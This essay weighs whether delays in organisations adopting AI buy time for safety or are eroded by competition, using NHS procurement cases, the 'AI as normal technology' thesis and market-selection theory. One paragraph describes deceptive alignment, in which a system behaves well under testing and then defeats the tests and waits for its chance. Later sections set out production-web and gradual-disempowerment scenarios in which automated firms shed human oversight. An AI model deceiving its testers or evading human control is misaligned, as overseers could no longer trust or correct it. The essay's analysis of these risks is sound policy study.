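# Do adoption frictions buy time for AI safety, or does competition favour firms without them?

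## What adoption frictions are and how they could matter for safety

An adoption friction is anything that delays an organisation's use of an available technology in real work. A hospital that wants an AI system has to find the money, choose a supplier, satisfy its safety and privacy staff, connect the system to old software and teach people to use it. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether this delay makes anyone safer. Some think it keeps risky uses rare while laws, defences and safety methods improve. Others expect new firms without old systems and controls to take business from cautious ones, ending the delay. Some also complain that frictions delay the wrong uses and do not delay dangerous ones.

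### From invention to diffusion

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. They use "innovation" to mean turning those methods into products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy as adoption rises. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can release a better model overnight without changing anything on a hospital ward. At the end of 2025, only about 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

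The stages matter for safety because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it. If they are right, whatever slows deployment also delays harm. This argument applies better to a hospital than to a criminal, who can use AI without waiting for a purchasing department's approval.

### One purchase, step by step

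The three main kinds of friction that organisations meet are procurement (choosing and paying for a product), governance (approving it) and integration (fitting it into existing software and work). Suppose a hospital in England buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in other software instead of only producing text for a person to read. This agent listens to a consultation, writes the note into the patient's record and orders tests. The hospital would meet all three frictions. Such products are on sale. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, the patient-record software company Oracle Health gave its clinical agent the ability to create orders autonomously in February 2026.

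The best-documented timings come from simpler tools that flag suspicious scans and leave every decision to a human. These timings are a rough guide for an agent, which would probably need at least as much review.

A proposed use of AI first needs someone's approval. At CommonSpirit Health, a US chain of 150 hospitals, a 25-member committee of technology, clinical, ethics and finance staff decides. The chain's chief information officer says in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) that the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses and dropped a supplier of note-taking AI that could not meet its terms on patient data. Intermountain Health, another US chain, aims to get from idea to decision in 30 days. The finance office can also refuse. *Beacon Health Pursues Innovation Through New EHR Platform* (Wicklund, 2026) reports that few projects at Beacon Health in Indiana go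 ahead if their cost exceeds the expected return.

Procurement is the next source of delay. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme that funded 66 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, to buy AI for chest scans. Suppliers first had to qualify for a national list by showing that they met device, privacy and security rules. Regional panels of radiologists, IT staff and others then scored between four and nine bids each, although some members doubted that they could tell the AI bids apart. The national programme had to approve each choice, and the trusts had to sign the contracts because the regional networks had no authority to sign for them. Queries and legal challenges from losing bidders caused further delays. The programme began in July 2023 and planned to have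 contracts by that November. In the three networks that the researchers followed most closely, contracts were signed in March, May and September 2024.

Next the hospital has to approve the product for use on its own patients. For AI that writes clinical notes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for a named Clinical Safety Officer, a safety case with a log of hazards, and a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the privacy risks and how the hospital will limit them. A pilot may last no more than four months, and the supplier must still meet all these requirements during it. Because the agent can also order tests, it falls under medical device law. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the medical devices regulator, explains that the law covers products meant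 for automated clinical actions but not some products that only transcribe and summarise. The hospital should not approve an agent that lacks the right certificate.

*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports how long this stage took at five NHS hospitals installing a tool to find spinal fractures on existing scans. Sign-off of the data protection assessment came 5 to 13 months after the project started. At one hospital, several officials had to sign, including the data protection officer and the Caldicott guardian, who is responsible for patient confidentiality. That hospital spent twelve months corresponding about whether the project was research or ordinary care. Its staff then raised questions about indemnity and procurement, and the hospital withdrew.

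The other four hospitals took a further 7 to 13 months to integrate the tool, which needed a server and a rule to forward the right scans to it. Two of the five hospitals had already secured the money but waited four and six months for any reply to their first IT request. At another, an outside contractor ran the radiology systems and did not start work until it had been paid £20,000. The forwarding rule then sent more than a hundred copies of the same scan, and after twelve weeks of work nobody had found the cause.

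The last step is the decision to go live. Trusts in the chest-scan programme tested their tools on old images, ran them in "shadow mode", outside clinical practice, and trained a few clinicians to teach the rest. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which sets out a checklist for NHS providers, leaves the final decision to each trust's existing governance bodies and refers unresolved disagreements to the trust's clinical safety or digital governance group. Permission can also be given in stages. At Duke's health system in the United States, a clinician who sets up a reusable AI task on patient records must review every result. Sharing the task with a group of roughly 6 to 20 users requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and release to everyone requires central approval and continued auditing. Only two tasks had been released to everyone, according to *Real-World Adoption,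 Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026).

The four hospitals that finished took 17 to 20 months to analyse a first scan, counting from April 2022, when most of them signed. The three chest-scan networks took two to nine months to get from contract to live use, with national support and, in some places, dedicated project managers. Even so, 23 of the 66 trusts still had no working tool in June 2025, nearly two years after the programme began.

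Much shorter times are possible. Stacey Johnston, the executive in charge of technology at Beacon, says in the notes to a software vendor's podcast (SeamlessMD, *Beacon's CIDEO Dr. Stacey Johnston*, 2026) that her organisation had an agent running after about three weeks of building. By her own account, the agent ordered 7,000 colon-cancer screening tests. The three weeks cover only the building of the agent, and Beacon already had an AI team and a governance council.

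Banks similarly check a supplier's finances, legal compliance, information security and incident handling before taking it on, and can reject it based on the answers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that the largest AI and cloud companies often decline to provide the information or audit rights banks want, and that young suppliers often do not know what a bank has to ask. An AI start-up that sells to banks is therefore slowed by the banks' adoption frictions, and can avoid them only by serving the banks' customers itself.

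### Protective controls and incidental frictions

Some of these delays come from protective controls, which exist to prevent harm, such as the data protection assessment, the hazard log, the shadow test and the clinician's signature. The contractor's fee, the six-month wait for a reply, the losing bidders' legal challenges and the retraining are incidental frictions, which are not designed to prevent harm.

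Many delays are partly protective and partly incidental. A privacy officer's review is a protective control, but the weeks a form waits while the only officer is on holiday are incidental. Vijjhalwar and colleagues found that each hospital had a single contact for such reviews, often without cover. The hospital that required the most forms, nine, signed off in five months, while one that required a single form took thirteen. Five hospitals are too few for a statistical conclusion, but they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor measure of the protection it gives.

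An organisation with a lot of friction does not necessarily have good controls, either. Slides from BCS, the British professional body for computing, quote research finding that in a typical NHS trust, three out of four digital tools that influence care do not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. US hospital committees examine newly bought AI but not the AI features that suppliers switch on in products already under contract, according to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026).

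The distinction matters most when an incumbent, an established firm with existing customers, systems and controls, competes with an AI-native firm, one that its founders designed around AI. The AI-native firm avoids most incidental frictions because it is new. It has no ageing scan archive, no outside contractor to pay and no staff with twenty years of other habits. But being new does not free it from protective controls, which it lacks only if it chooses to or if the rules allow it. British data protection law applies to new clinics and old hospitals alike, whereas no law requires a new clinic to set up a committee like CommonSpirit's.

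Rules do leave such gaps. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should test and oversee their models. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the agencies, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. This leaves much of the decision about testing an AI agent to the bank. Firms can also seek out gaps through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a firm, legal form or place where a rule does not bind.

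### Safety time

Safety time is the time between a risky use becoming possible and becoming common, counted only to the extent that people use it to reduce the risk. Adoption frictions therefore add safety time only if they delay the risky use and people work to reduce the risk in the meantime, for example by writing rules, testing products or building defences.

England's guidance on note-writing AI shows how a regulator can use a delay. NHS England published the first version in April 2025 and the third in July 2026. A hospital that signed a contract in April 2025 and moved at the pace of the spinal-fracture project would have gone live between September and December 2026. By then, the regulator had settled that products for automated clinical actions count as medical devices. The hospital would have learned nothing about its agent while waiting in an IT queue, but the wait would have given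 the regulator time. One rule also became looser during those fifteen months. The second version had treated AI summaries as likely to make a product a medical device, but the July letter exempted some products that produce them. Whether that change added to the risk depends on how much harm the old requirement had prevented.

The delay that matters is how long it takes for enough of the industry to adopt a use of AI that it becomes common. The industry can reach that point even if some hospitals are slow to adopt it.

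### Market selection

An industry can change either because its firms change what they do or through market selection, in which the firms that already do things differently grow while the rest shrink.

In a hypothetical industry, an incumbent has 90 percent of the business and uses AI agents for a tenth of its work, while an AI-native firm has the other 10 percent and uses agents for everything. Agents then do 19 percent of the industry's work (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1). If the incumbent doubles its use of agents, the figure rises to 28 percent (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1). It also rises to 28 percent if the incumbent keeps using agents for a tenth of its work but loses a ninth of its business to the AI-native firm (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1). The new uses pass through the incumbent's committees only when the incumbent itself adopts more agents.

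Incumbents can respond to such a threat by cutting incidental frictions. In May 2026 the NHS's shared purchasing service opened a £900 million framework meant to make AI easier to buy (Digital Health, *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework*, 2026). University Hospitals in Cleveland plans to automatically approve some AI uses that carry no material risk and keep fuller review for riskier tools (Becker's Hospital Review, *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*). Incumbents can also cut protective controls, and when each firm cuts safety because its rivals do, the competition is a race to the bottom.

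The dispute therefore comes down to two claims. One is that adoption frictions delay risky uses of AI and that people use the delay to make those uses safer. The other is that competition moves business to firms with fewer frictions and so shortens the delay, perhaps until little remains. Both can be partly true. Competition might remove the contractor's fee and the old archive within a few years but not the data protection review, which the law requires of every firm. A control that a firm adopted by choice is more vulnerable to competition, because once a rival does without it, it lasts only as long as the firm's managers, customers or insurers are willing to pay for it.

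## The case that frictions slow risky uses of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument that AI will reach risky work slowly enough for institutions to keep up. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it is like electricity or the internet, which transformed economies but remained a tool that people controlled. They expect AI's transformation to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a restatement of their original essay, they explain that they expect gradual effects even if models keep improving rapidly, because much of what limits AI's effects lies outside the models. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would therefore be evidence against their argument, but impressive new models are not.

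### Why deployment is slow

If harm comes mainly from deployment, it matters how long deployment takes. Narayanan divides the process into four stages, which he illustrates with software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. First, laboratories improve their models. Companies then build the models into products such as coding agents. Next, programmers learn to use the products well, which has meant moving from casual experiments to more careful methods. Finally, the industry reorganises, perhaps with companies writing their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan calls this last stage adaptation. He thinks it takes decades, as it did when factories reorganised around electric power, and that it has barely begun even in software.

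A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. If the four stages took one, two, five and twenty years, making the first instantaneous would shorten the total from 28 years to 27.

The later stages depend on things a better model cannot supply. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. New medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of trials involving thousands of people. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and privacy concerns discourage organisations from sharing the rest. Some changes also require many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks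 of not modernising it are plain.

However, the longest of these delays comes before the full economic benefit, and serious harm can happen sooner. An agent can order the wrong test in a hospital that has not been redesigned around AI. The relevant delay for safety is therefore the shorter one before ordinary use.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this delay is longest where mistakes do the most harm. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they compiled about 50 applications of machine learning that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old kinds of simple statistical models. More complex methods were rare, and none of the applications used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think the main reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation they will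 face. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, often enforce this caution.

The list is better evidence of a lag than of its cause. Organisations may also have kept the old methods because newer ones cost more or were only slightly better at predicting. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research on why the lag occurs.

### The Epic sepsis tool

Their main example of a fault that testing didn't catch comes from a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the US patient-record software company Epic, seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

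The model was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Antibiotics treat sepsis, so a prescription in an old record often means a doctor already suspected it. The model could therefore score well by using prescriptions that reflected a doctor's suspicion. But a hospital needs the warning before anyone suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription for the model to use.

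An invented example shows how far this can inflate a test result. Suppose the test records contain 90 cases of sepsis, and doctors had already prescribed antibiotics in 60 of them. A model that flags all 60, plus 10 of the other 30, detects 70 of the 90 cases, or 78 percent. But the doctors needed warnings only about the 30 patients whose sepsis they had not yet recognised, and the model misses 20 of them, or two thirds.

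Testing the model on more old records would not have revealed the problem, because they contain prescriptions too. Someone had to check when each piece of information becomes available, or run the tool on current patients and compare its alerts with their outcomes. Running it in shadow mode, as NHS trusts did with their chest-scan tools, could catch such a fault before it affected care.

The example shows that hospitals have good reason to be cautious, but it is weaker evidence that they are, since they used the tool and it failed there. A slow roll-out would have exposed fewer patients while someone checked the alerts, but without those checks it would only have delayed the failure.

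### Minor tasks before major ones

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with consequential decisions. The staged permissions at Duke's health system are a formal version of this practice.

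Narayanan's keynote gives organisations a reason not to hurry through these trials. His team tested models that three leading AI companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks every time, so that a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time, so that the company cannot safely leave it unsupervised on any of them. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these cases. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently be general-purpose and automated, but not if the stakes are high.

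Trials of this kind are useful only if behaviour on minor tasks predicts behaviour on major ones. A system might behave well during testing and badly once it has more power, which is known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings, using other AI to detect deception and relying on defences outside the model. People who expect superintelligent AI reply that such a system could defeat any of these tests and wait for its chance. Tests can also fail to predict the later behaviour of less advanced systems, as they did with the Epic tool, which passed without deceiving anyone.

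Many steps separate a new model from serious harm, and institutions can act at any of them. A hospital can give an agent access only to the records it needs, monitor what it does and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device law limit what doctors do with a chatbot, however capable it is. Regulators can also add controls later, though sometimes only after an accident. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

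### The reply to the worry about competition

A firm that skips these precautions might take business from one that takes them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom are an old problem with a known remedy, regulation. Their examples, all from the US, are fire safety in garment factories, food and worker safety in meatpacking, and the early safety records of steamboats, mines and aviation. Companies could neglect safety because other people bore the consequences, and because customers and workers could not easily judge the safety of a product or workplace. Regulation ended these races by making companies bear the consequences themselves. Regulators can inspect how firms work, make them liable for harm, or require labels and certificates that let buyers judge safety.

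On this view, AI races arise within particular sectors, and are more likely where harm is hard to trace. When a vehicle crashes, the cause is relatively easy to establish and the company's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the more careful self-driving companies have also done better in the market. With social media, by contrast, researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on these algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

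Mistakes by AI-native firms could be easy or hard to detect. If a clinic's agent prescribes the wrong drug, the record may show exactly what happened, but a customer who gets poor pension advice from a firm's agent may not find out for twenty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They compare AI used in ordinary work to nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one for nuclear weapons and faced a strong public backlash in many countries.

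Frictions may still not survive competition. The reply relies on the law to restore controls that competition removes, and the law can take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor date the race in mining to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They even expect competition to defeat one common control, the requirement that a human approve every action an AI takes. In most settings, they write, the human will become a rubber stamp or the system will be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops, which slow the work less, so a rival gains less by going without them.

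### Faster AI does not mean faster adoption

Economists at Citadel Securities, a US trading firm, made a related argument in February 2026 in response to Citrini's widely read *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which AI rapidly displaces office workers. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." According to Fortune (2026), Citadel thinks Citrini wrongly assumed that if AI can write code to improve itself, its use in the economy will compound in the same way.

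Technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, according to Citadel. Adoption is slow while the technology is expensive, accelerates as costs fall and supporting infrastructure develops, and levels off once the remaining users have less to gain. Investors tend to assume that the steep middle of the curve will continue. Citadel expects AI adoption to level off too, because fitting AI into organisations is costly, regulation emerges, and each further use brings less benefit than the last.

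The supply of computing power also limits the use of AI. Suppose an AI system can write a report for $30 of computing and an employee can write it for $50, so a firm uses the AI. If many firms do the same and the extra demand doubles the price of computing, the AI's report costs $60 and the firm goes back to its employee. Software that improves itself does not remove this limit, because chips, data centres and power plants still take time to build.

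In April, Citadel's strategist Frank Flight explained in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that agents that work for hours must keep reprocessing a growing record of what they have done, so each task needs more computing as agents take on longer work. He cites Uber's chief technology officer, who was reported on April 14 as saying that the budget he thought he would need was already "blown away". If that was the whole year's budget, Flight calculates, Uber was spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate. The overspending shows that heavy use of AI is expensive, but it may also mean that Uber's staff took up AI much faster than its managers expected.

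Citadel was writing about jobs and markets, and its argument applies only partly to safety. An S-curve can take four years or forty, so regulators cannot infer from its shape alone how much time is left. The slow early stage is also followed by the fastest one. Expensive computing discourages the uses that are worth least to buyers, which are not necessarily the riskiest.

Competition can remove only some of the limits that Citadel lists, which are physical capital, energy, regulatory approvals and organisational change. An AI-native firm avoids much of the organisational change, but it still has to buy computing at the market price and obtain any approvals the law requires.

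### Barriers as a cost

Narayanan and Kapoor want useful AI to spread, and they see many of the barriers to it as harmful. For example, people already take questions about taxes and welfare to chatbots because cautious governments have been slow to offer such services themselves. Moving too fast also does harm, as when New York City's chatbot, which the city had evidently not tested enough, told businesses to break the law.

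They object to rules that treat a whole field as risky. An insurer might use AI to decide claims or merely to turn scanned forms into text, and a rule that classes all insurance as high-risk burdens both uses. They also think a rule is badly designed if it recognises only full automation and human approval of each decision, because firms then have no reason to develop other forms of oversight.

Good regulation can speed up adoption. A 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped people trust online transactions. When the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that regulation often prohibits productive uses of AI, in many cases for good reasons, and will have to change before those uses can spread.

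In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani in founding STABL, a non-profit research organisation that studies the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. In practice, such reform would remove many incidental frictions while keeping or redesigning protective controls. AI would then spread faster, and safety would depend more on the quality of the controls and less on delay.

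### Where the argument stops

The 2025 essay excludes military AI because its classified capabilities and competitive pressures need separate analysis. The essay also acknowledges that a company could become so large that its failure would be catastrophic. In that case, the eventual failure of careless firms offers little reassurance.

Another exception is very rapid adoption, which could prevent regulators from intervening in time. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They called the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to track. In their view, regulation already lags behind technology, and faster adoption would worsen the lag.

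Self-improving AI is harder for them to accommodate. In the main text of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they apply the argument even to this case, on the grounds that a system cannot remove limits such as licensing or clinical trials by redesigning itself. They concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. In his keynote, Narayanan similarly says the framework is correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as self-improvement, though he doubts that such a break would quickly transform the economy. STABL's founders say the world needs more evidence on several matters, including the prospects of self-improvement.

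The most important limit of this argument for safety concerns deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not the claim that its dangers would be equally manageable. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that they had never based both claims on slow diffusion, which does not hold back attackers. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

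Adoption frictions do not delay misuse. Governments or AI companies could delay it by restricting access to the most capable models, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that this would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. They propose using those months to test the security of hospitals, schools and power grids with the help of AI, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

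They do not think governments have done enough of this work, and they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026, even on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. If they are right about that, at least some of the time that slow adoption has provided so far has gone unused and does not count as safety time.

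## The case that competition favours firms without frictions

Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence of slow adoption from hospitals, courts and insurers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster AI progress than they do, disagrees with this focus on cautious users. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive" users.

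### The most aggressive users

The group concedes that even the most aggressive hospital will probably be careful about installing a tool like Epic's. But a doctor can open ChatGPT without waiting for the hospital to buy or approve it. The group cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. People often use such tools against company policy.

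These doctors and lawyers bypass their employers' frictions, but this moves no business from one employer to another. The hospital keeps its patients, and its committee remains in place but never sees the AI use. Both figures count people rather than decisions, so they do not show how much of the work AI influences. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has missed anything still makes the decision.

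The adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, the government and the military, not hospitals or law firms. AI companies face little regulation and can use their latest models immediately, and the group expects them to use those models to build better ones. A company with superintelligent AI could then use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. In that case, slow adoption by ordinary firms would do little to delay the danger.

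In an ordinary industry, however, one aggressive firm cannot end the delay alone. If a clinic with 1 percent of the patients adopts a risky use of AI, that use becomes common only if other clinics copy it or lose their patients to it. The exception is a use so dangerous that one firm's mistake would be catastrophic.

### Low average adoption can hide fast change

Business could move to firms that adopt AI aggressively without changing adoption figures much. The economist Eric Crampton raises this possibility in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post whose title alludes to Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms destroy old ones. He accepts Citadel Securities' point that institutions adopt AI slowly. But if the firms that use AI well become productive enough, he asks, "wouldn't we expect the laggards to be winnowed out?"

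Suppose 5 of an industry's 100 firms use AI agents for all their work and the other 95 use none. A survey of firms would show 5 percent adoption, even if those five firms had won 40 percent of the business and agents therefore did 40 percent of the work. A survey of workers could understate adoption even more, because firms that rely on agents need fewer staff.

Crampton is tentative, adding "I dunno". His example is Aella, a blogger who used Anthropic's Claude to make better charts than New Zealand's statistics agency had ever published. This shows that AI can help one person outdo a large institution at some tasks, but a government agency does not lose its market when that happens. Crampton also notes that highly productive and far less productive firms coexist in the same industries. When the gap is wide, the less productive firms have a lot to lose, but their survival suggests that competition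 often fails to remove them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar prediction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". He expects start-ups to help established firms adopt AI, and if that does not work, they may "simply disrupt the incumbents directly". Amodei is writing about jobs, but which of these happens also matters for safety, because if start-ups replace an established firm, its own controls no longer govern how its customers are served.

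### How market selection works

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explains how an industry can change even if no firm in it does. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of travel changes although nobody has changed route.

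Firms need profits to survive, whether those profits come from reasoning or luck. Alchian points out that the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody tries hard, and in the same way a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

He applies this to a rise in wages. Employers might all truthfully tell a researcher that they will not change the size of their workforces. But firms that use less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the industry's average use of labour falls anyway.

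AI could make a protective control a bigger competitive disadvantage in the same way. Suppose a lender's staff take five days to prepare a loan decision and one day to review it. A rival that skips the review saves a sixth of the time. If agents can prepare the decision in an hour but the review still takes a day, skipping it saves almost all the time, and the rival can answer the customer the same morning.

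Alchian thought that firms also adapt by imitating whatever seems to have made others successful. He expected new conditions to change which firms dominate only if those conditions last "very long".

### Why incumbents might not respond

We would normally expect an incumbent to fight back when a rival is taking its customers. In *Disruptive Technologies* (1995), the business scholars Joseph Bower and Clayton Christensen asked why leading companies so often fail to stay on top when technologies or markets change. Christensen's answer became known as the theory of disruptive innovation.

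Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) restate the theory in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* An incumbent keeps improving its products for its most demanding and profitable customers, until the products are better than its other customers need. Entrants offer those other customers something simpler and usually cheaper, or sell to people who previously bought nothing. The incumbent gives up this business because the profits are small. The entrants then have to compete with one another on price, so the most capable improve their products to win the incumbent's more profitable customers. Most of those customers switch only when the quality satisfies them.

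Netflix, for example, began in 1997 by mailing DVDs to film enthusiasts and online shoppers. Most customers of the video-rental chain Blockbuster rented new releases on impulse and did not want to wait days for a DVD. Streaming later won them over. An entrant that attacks an incumbent's main market directly can expect a much stronger response. In Christensen's study of disk-drive makers, only 6 percent of entrants succeeded when they tried to beat incumbents with better versions of existing products.

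In the theory of disruptive innovation, existing customers and established ways of making a profit hold incumbents back, as Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) explain in *Disruptive Innovation*, a history of the idea. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) describes the resulting dilemma, in which managers risk missing disruptive rivals by doing what they need to succeed, such as listening to customers. These are incidental frictions, and safety controls are not part of the theory.

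An AI-native clinic might start with people who cannot get a doctor's appointment and later compete for everyone else. If patients can judge safety, the clinic will have to add controls before most of them switch; otherwise, short waits and pleasant conversations may be enough to attract them. A disruptive firm can also follow stricter rules than the firms it displaces. Christensen and his co-authors give the example of walk-in clinics that treat a limited number of disorders by standard protocols, whereas family doctors often rely on experience.

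### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines what market selection might do once companies can automate management. In his story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to manage their staff directly. Companies that do not automate their decisions "begin to fall behind". The automated companies negotiate faster and increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can easily prove harm in court. Some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

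Critch then varies the details of the story. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. Each version ends the same way, because competition removes the slow steps regardless of who performs them. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. He concludes that changing one company or AI system would not be enough, and that societies also need to reduce the competitive pressure. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a related result about jobs. In its formal model, competing firms automate more than is best for them jointly, even though they can all see the resulting loss of spending.

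However, an automated company could be as fast as its rivals and still use the proceeds as its owners want. Critch's story therefore also requires that human checks be slow enough for companies to gain by dropping them, and that automated checks be poor substitutes.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI does that work, the systems no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases have less effect because people have less money and influence.

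Kulveit and co-authors expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, so companies with strict human oversight will suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage". They expect investors to prefer AI-driven firms, which can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. Once firms expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train anyone for it, which makes automation harder to reverse.

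The paper also offers a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on regulation to end races to the bottom. As companies grow richer by replacing people, they can spend more on influencing policy and public opinion. They might then be powerful enough to block stricter rules that would restrain them.

This is only a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The forecast also holds only if oversight costs firms more than it saves them, and better AI does not guarantee that it will.

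### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out a complete argument about protective controls. Their claims can be combined into one with five premises:

1. Competing firms differ in their protective controls.
2. The controls cost a firm more than they return to it.
3. The difference between firms persists.
4. Business moves to the lax firms before incumbents adapt or governments tighten the rules.
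5. Customers, courts and regulators do not punish lax firms enough to cancel their advantage.

If all five are true, uncontrolled uses of AI become common even if no careful firm ever relaxes its controls.

Firms' written controls differ, but their practice may differ much less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers overseeing coding agents trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people short of time prioritised finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. If a bank's reviewers approve almost everything, the bank pays for a control that protects few people, and little safety is lost when its customers move to a rival without reviewers. Researchers could measure the difference in practice by planting errors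 in agents' work at firms with and without such controls and counting how many the staff catch.

Most of the evidence that controls put companies at a disadvantage is about speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how AI companies hand their research over to agents, points out that a process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. It quotes a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Without any waiting, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time. Removing approvals could save at most that much time, and probably less, because some of the waiting may be for new instructions.

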